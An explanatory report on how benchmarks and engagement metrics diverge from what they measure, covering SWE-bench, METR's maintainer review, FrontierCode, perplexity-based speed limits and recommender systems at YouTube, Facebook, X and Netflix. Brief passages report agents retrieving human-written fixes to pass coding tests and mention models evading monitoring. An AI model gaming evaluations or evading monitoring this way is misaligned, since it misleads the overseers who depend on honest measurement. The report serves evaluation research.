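The engineers judged 65.9% of the tasks sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 14 points. But broken tasks could account for at most 34 of the 57 points gained, so at least 23 points must have come from the other tasks. Ability is the most likely source of those points, since OpenAI's February checks had found much less memorisation on SWE-bench Pro and no model that could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

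Differences in scaffolds, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files, may account for some of the rest. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% with a plain command-line scaffold and 52.1% with OpenAI's own. CAIS also found that, without safeguards, agents could look up the human-written fix in a project's version history or online. They can do this even if the fix was not in their training data, and keeping the answer key private would not prevent it if the fix is available elsewhere.

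### Grading on whether a maintainer would accept the code

A fix can pass sound tests and still be unacceptable to the maintainers who run the project. In a March 2026 study by the independent evaluator METR, four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models and 47 human fixes that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a human or a model had written each fix.

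The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so their judgement was noisy. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their automated test scores. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others failed to solve the problem or broke other code.

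The models had one attempt at a fix, while a human developer usually gets feedback and revises, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

The study also contains evidence for the old benchmark. Maintainers accepted more fixes from the later models, so higher test scores went with more useful work. Acceptance seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Exposure to the fixes could have raised both measures, because a maintainer would probably also accept a fix that the model remembered from the original project.

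METR's findings conflict somewhat with OpenAI's claim about overly strict tests. Maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the automated tests on 27 tasks, and found valid fixes for only one task. The sample is small, and a task can have an unfair test even if the fix reviewed is also bad. Still, the result suggests that overly strict tests on SWE-bench Verified rejected fewer good fixes than the number of flawed tasks might imply.

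The coding company Cognition based its FrontierCode benchmark on maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) argued that models could already write correct code and that a benchmark should test whether a maintainer would merge it, meaning accept it into the project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, evaluators grade each fix with hidden tests and a list of criteria that maintainers wrote, including clean style and following the project's conventions. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in its comparison.

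This is an improvement in construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For now, it also leaves room for higher scores. But a list of criteria is still a proxy for a maintainer's judgement, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the criteria without making its code easier to maintain. Realistic grading can also make models harder to tell apart. The main part of version 1.1 has 100 tasks, so a model that passes half of them has a standard error of 5 points. Two models near that level would need to be about 14 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test, if their errors were independent.

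People have had less time to find faults in FrontierCode, and Epoch AI rates version 1.1 "Not enough info". If its scores climb as they did on SWE-bench Pro, the grading will need to be audited before anyone can attribute the climb to better code.

### Famous problems as a benchmark

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid several of these difficulties, which makes them a good measure of what AI can prove. No model can have memorised a proof that nobody has written, and mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct.

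*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September 2026, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major outstanding problems, but argue that AI companies harm the discipline by using such problems as a benchmark. They describe solving a problem as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures by 18 September.

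They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable proxy for understanding, because a mathematician nearly always had to find new ideas to do it. Others then studied and simplified those ideas and eventually put them into textbooks. An AI company can now aim directly at the solution and announce it before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. This resembles the causal form of Goodhart's law, since more proofs do not by themselves produce the understanding that used to accompany them.

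Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He grants that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that an AI's proof may need many mathematicians to interpret it, as some human proofs do, and does not think this is necessarily a defect.

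Nguyen is right that a proof can come first and understanding later. The medallists' stronger point is that if companies and universities reward only the first solution, mathematicians have less reason to spend years explaining someone else's. Neither the declaration nor Nguyen's reply includes a measure of understanding that could show whether this is happening.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

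The other dispute concerns perplexity, which has no fixed list of questions and measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. Its perplexity is e raised to that loss, and lower values are better. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

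Perplexity can still show small improvements after question-based benchmarks saturate. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it as a common measure to inform safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers could set limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and agree not to cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers using perplexity to limiting computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power.

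Perplexity has also remained useful when developers optimise for it. They try to reduce loss directly in pretraining, yet lower loss has gone along with better performance in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). This counts against a simple version of Thomas and Uminsky's argument, in which a measure that machines optimise should be especially likely to fail.

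A limit would change the incentive, because a developer near it would want the figure to look worse. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's proposal but objected to basing a limit on loss. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports his argument that a developer could change its training methods so that the loss rose while the model remained just as capable, which would make the limit very easy to evade.

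Kaplan also points out that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's overall capability scores for them are 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 versus 149). A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

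He also worries that limiting pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. These objections apply most strongly to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki also suggested using other measurements.

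Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would not prevent. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the most capable models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading private models, the limit would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would carry over directly, particularly if a limit forced developers to look for gains elsewhere, in which case progress could slow by less.

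Kaplan would therefore also track a model's capability once all training is done, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover much of what perplexity leaves out. But measuring capability after training requires tests of what the finished model can do, and developers would again have to replace those tests as they saturate.

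## How recommender systems trained on engagement diverge from what users value

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or films to show each user. Many companies train theirs on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent, as a proxy for what users value. Developers can retire a benchmark that has stopped being useful, but a recommender system relies on its metrics every time someone opens an app. These systems are probably the best example in support of Thomas and Uminsky's argument, because the company and the people who post are trying to raise the same numbers that the software is trained to raise.

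### From recorded behaviour to a ranked feed

Twitter, now called X, receives about 400 million new posts a day, and a user reads a few hundred of them, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A typical feed chooses among posts in five steps:

1. Gather candidates. On the Chinese short-video platform that Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) describe in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, this step cuts billions of videos to several million.
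2. Predict, for each candidate, how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it or keep watching.
3. Multiply each probability by a weight, add up the results, and show the posts with the highest totals.
4. Record what the user does.
5. Retrain the prediction models on those records.

Suppose a feed counts only likes and replies. A certain user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 4% chance of liking post B and a 6% chance of replying to it.

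| Post | Score if a reply counts the same as a like | Score if a reply counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| B | 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10 | 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64 |

B ranks higher once a reply is worth more than 1.2 likes, even though what the user values has not changed. More accurate predictions would not help, since the probabilities in the example are already exact. Training improves the predictions, but people at the company choose the weights, and on Luo and colleagues' platform they do so to suit business goals.

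Retraining adds another difficulty because the data cover only items the system has shown. If the system underestimates someone's interest in a topic, it rarely shows them that topic and so collects little evidence of the error.

### Why people engage with things they do not value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one reflective, and treats the reflective preferences as the user's real ones. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The guest may want the host to refill the bowl, or may hope the host will take it away.

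After each item in the feed, the reflective side wants to continue with probability q. While it does, an item is worth v on average, and the time it takes is worth W, the value of doing something else. Each item also has a probability p of triggering an impulse to see one more, in which case the user continues regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The averages for a visit are then:

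- Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the reflective side wants ten items on average and gains half a point from each. Increasing moreishness has this effect:

| Moreishness (p) | Average items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
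| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that adjusts only p to maximise viewing will stop at 15 items, where the visit is worth nothing to the user. It could have reached 14 items with no moreishness by offering material that stayed interesting for longer, and the visit would have been worth 7 points. The platform cannot tell from session length whether a visit was worth 7 points or 1.

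Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, so engagement and value can diverge even without greed. In their model, if more moreish items (those that make users want to keep consuming) are also more valuable, engagement and value can rise together for a while before they diverge. The model proves that this divergence can happen, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

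### YouTube's successive measures

YouTube's suggestions originally favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading thumbnails. In a 2012 blog post, *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube announced that it now favoured videos that led to longer viewing sessions. It reasoned that if people watched more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found".

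When YouTube switched from optimizing its recommendations for clicks to optimizing for watch time in 2012, views immediately fell 20%, according to the company's later account, *On YouTube's recommendation system*. The change was probably still an improvement. A tennis fan looking for match highlights might click on several videos of people talking about the match before finding one that showed them, and each disappointing click would have counted as a success.

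Creators adapted to what they thought the new system rewarded. Some made shorter videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, and others made longer videos to accumulate more watch time. YouTube warned that neither tactic would reliably work, because the system evaluated the whole viewing session.

Watch time was also a flawed measure, since people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few viewers respond, so a model predicts the missing ratings. YouTube tests these predictions against survey responses held out of the training data, but this test does not check whether the ratings themselves capture what a video was worth to the viewer.

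YouTube itself considers satisfaction a limited goal, because someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it also uses human evaluators' judgements of quality. A model extends these judgements to the rest of the site, and they can override the other signals. Because the importance of each signal varies between viewers, outsiders cannot easily tell how much star ratings count relative to watch time.

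### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018, Facebook's head of News Feed announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the feed would favour posts that started conversations, especially among friends and family. The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

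Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that internal documents showed another motive, a fall in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. The new system gave one point for a like, five points for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 points for a significant comment. If the replies in the invented example were significant comments, post B would score 1.84 and post A 0.40. Facebook put the first version together in just over a month, according to an internal note quoted by CNN Business, though a spokeswoman said the company had done significant research and tested several versions.

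By some measures, the change worked. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, users considered posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had become worse.

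Facebook's researchers also found that publishers and political parties were posting more outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change to the algorithm had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Both the party and BuzzFeed had reasons to blame the algorithm, and BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades.

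Facebook's own tests are better evidence. Its ranking boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for political and health information reduced the spread of false content, and the company made that change in the spring of 2020. An employee who proposed extending the change reported that Zuckerberg would not approve a launch "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI, its measure of "meaningful social interactions", to improve users' well-being, but the measure became a reason to reject a change that might have helped them.

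### Comparing the feed with what users say they want

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues ran a study of 806 American Twitter users, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated these tweets in random order.

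The tweets that the engagement ranking selected expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Overall, participants said they slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets (0.06), and only for political tweets did they clearly prefer the recent ones (0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, but users' stated preferences suggest that they got very little extra value from that time.

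Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem. Each feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had already selected, so a platform with millions of posts might get different results.

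The effects on readers may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram that found the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political polarisation within three months. But an experiment that changes some users' feeds cannot detect changes in what everybody posts, such as the Polish party's move to negative messages.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests why replies might cause problems. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and identified the values that posts expressed. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with users' own (−0.15). In a replication,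 this second correlation was still negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched users' values, but replies did not, perhaps because people reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. This could produce a loop in which people who argue with posts are shown more posts to argue with. The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers recorded 961 acts of engagement, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, which suggests about 65 replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

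### A campaign against late-night viewing

Luo and colleagues studied a campaign meant to reduce engagement. For a week in 2022, a Chinese platform slightly boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random tenth of users, and it stopped for each user once one such video had appeared. In a sample of 200,000 people, 18.5% of the treatment group received one of these videos, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

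Late-night use rose by 14.75% across the treatment group, and total use rose by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as one would expect if the reminders caused the increase.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content. These users' responses to the reminders revealed their interest, and the system retrained on those responses and showed them more of what celebrity fans tend to like. Recommendations did shift towards games, anime and sport, and the shift outlasted the campaign.

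Random assignment makes the rise hard to dispute, but the explanation is less certain. Celebrity entertainment grew only from about 2.03% of recommendations to 2.06%, and games from 3.9% to 4.1%. These averages include the many users who never saw a reminder, so the change was larger for those who did. It still looks small compared with the rise in viewing. People who stay up later may also watch different things, which would change the records even if the reminders kept them awake for some other reason.

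Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as a better match between users and content. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the feed could have produced the same figures by becoming harder to stop watching. More viewing at three in the morning is weak evidence that people were better off.

### What personalisation gets right

Without some form of ranking, people would struggle to find much of what they like. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated from the viewing records of two million Netflix subscribers that showing everyone the most popular titles would cut engagement by 12%, and that returning to the kind of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier would cut it by 4%. The gains from the current recommender came mostly from matching titles to the right people, and much less from simply showing someone a title.

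An experiment with 8.5 million subscribers supports this. For 60 days in 2025, Netflix froze the recommender for one group and kept improving it for another. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report that the improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles.

Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit, even though engagement is associated with satisfaction and retention. Aridor and colleagues are less cautious and treat higher engagement as the key test of whether new recommendations serve users better. Inferring benefit from engagement is probably safer for Netflix than for an endless feed, since picking a film takes more thought than not swiping a video away. All the researchers on the experiment worked for Netflix at the time.

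A Facebook employee gave similar evidence in a 2018 presentation, which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The employee wrote that usage fell immediately wherever the company turned ranking off, but argued that ranking had also made friendships on the site less meaningful, because users could now add people they hardly knew without having to see their dull posts. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments.

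Some criticism of engagement has also gone too far. Thomas and Uminsky list YouTube's contribution to radicalisation among the most alarming failures of AI, citing research from 2019. They also cite Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, who argued that watch time favoured conspiracy theories because viewers who distrust other media stay on YouTube. But Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that what people watch does not show whether the algorithm or their own preferences led them to it. Later studies that Milli and colleagues summarise found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were looking for them.

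YouTube also reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted tabloid-style videos, which counts against the theory that sensational content maximises viewing. However, in 2019 the company also began demoting "borderline" videos, such as conspiracy theories that do not quite break its rules. Americans then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Audits that use data from after that change cannot rule out problems with the earlier system. The drop suggests that YouTube had been recommending some of this material to people who had not asked for it, but the amount is unknown without the starting level. The evidence that these recommendations radicalised ordinary viewers is weak.

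### Surveys, retention and user controls

Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that ranking by survey answers can make users more likely to keep using a service, which would give companies a commercial reason to do it. They also cite a Twitter experiment in which moving politically hostile posts down the feed did not reduce liking or sharing. But survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, and most rankings still depend mainly on engagement.

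Retention, or whether people still use a service months later, is harder to raise with tricks than a single evening's viewing. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, it would show when a platform drives its users away but would show little before then, because the user returns whether a visit is worth 7 points or 1. A company that judged the sleep campaign by activity two months later would have counted the extra late-night viewing as a success.

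User controls provide information that viewing records cannot. In research by the Mozilla Foundation, YouTube users described watching "guilty pleasures" and clickbait that they did not want the site to recommend again. YouTube has "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" buttons for this, but Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) noted in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* that little was known about whether the buttons worked or whether users knew about them. Studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that people often struggle to get the recommendations they want even with such controls. Part of the difficulty is the amount of viewing data. A typical user of the Chinese platform receives about 400 videos a day, and the system can record how long they watch each one even if they never press a button.
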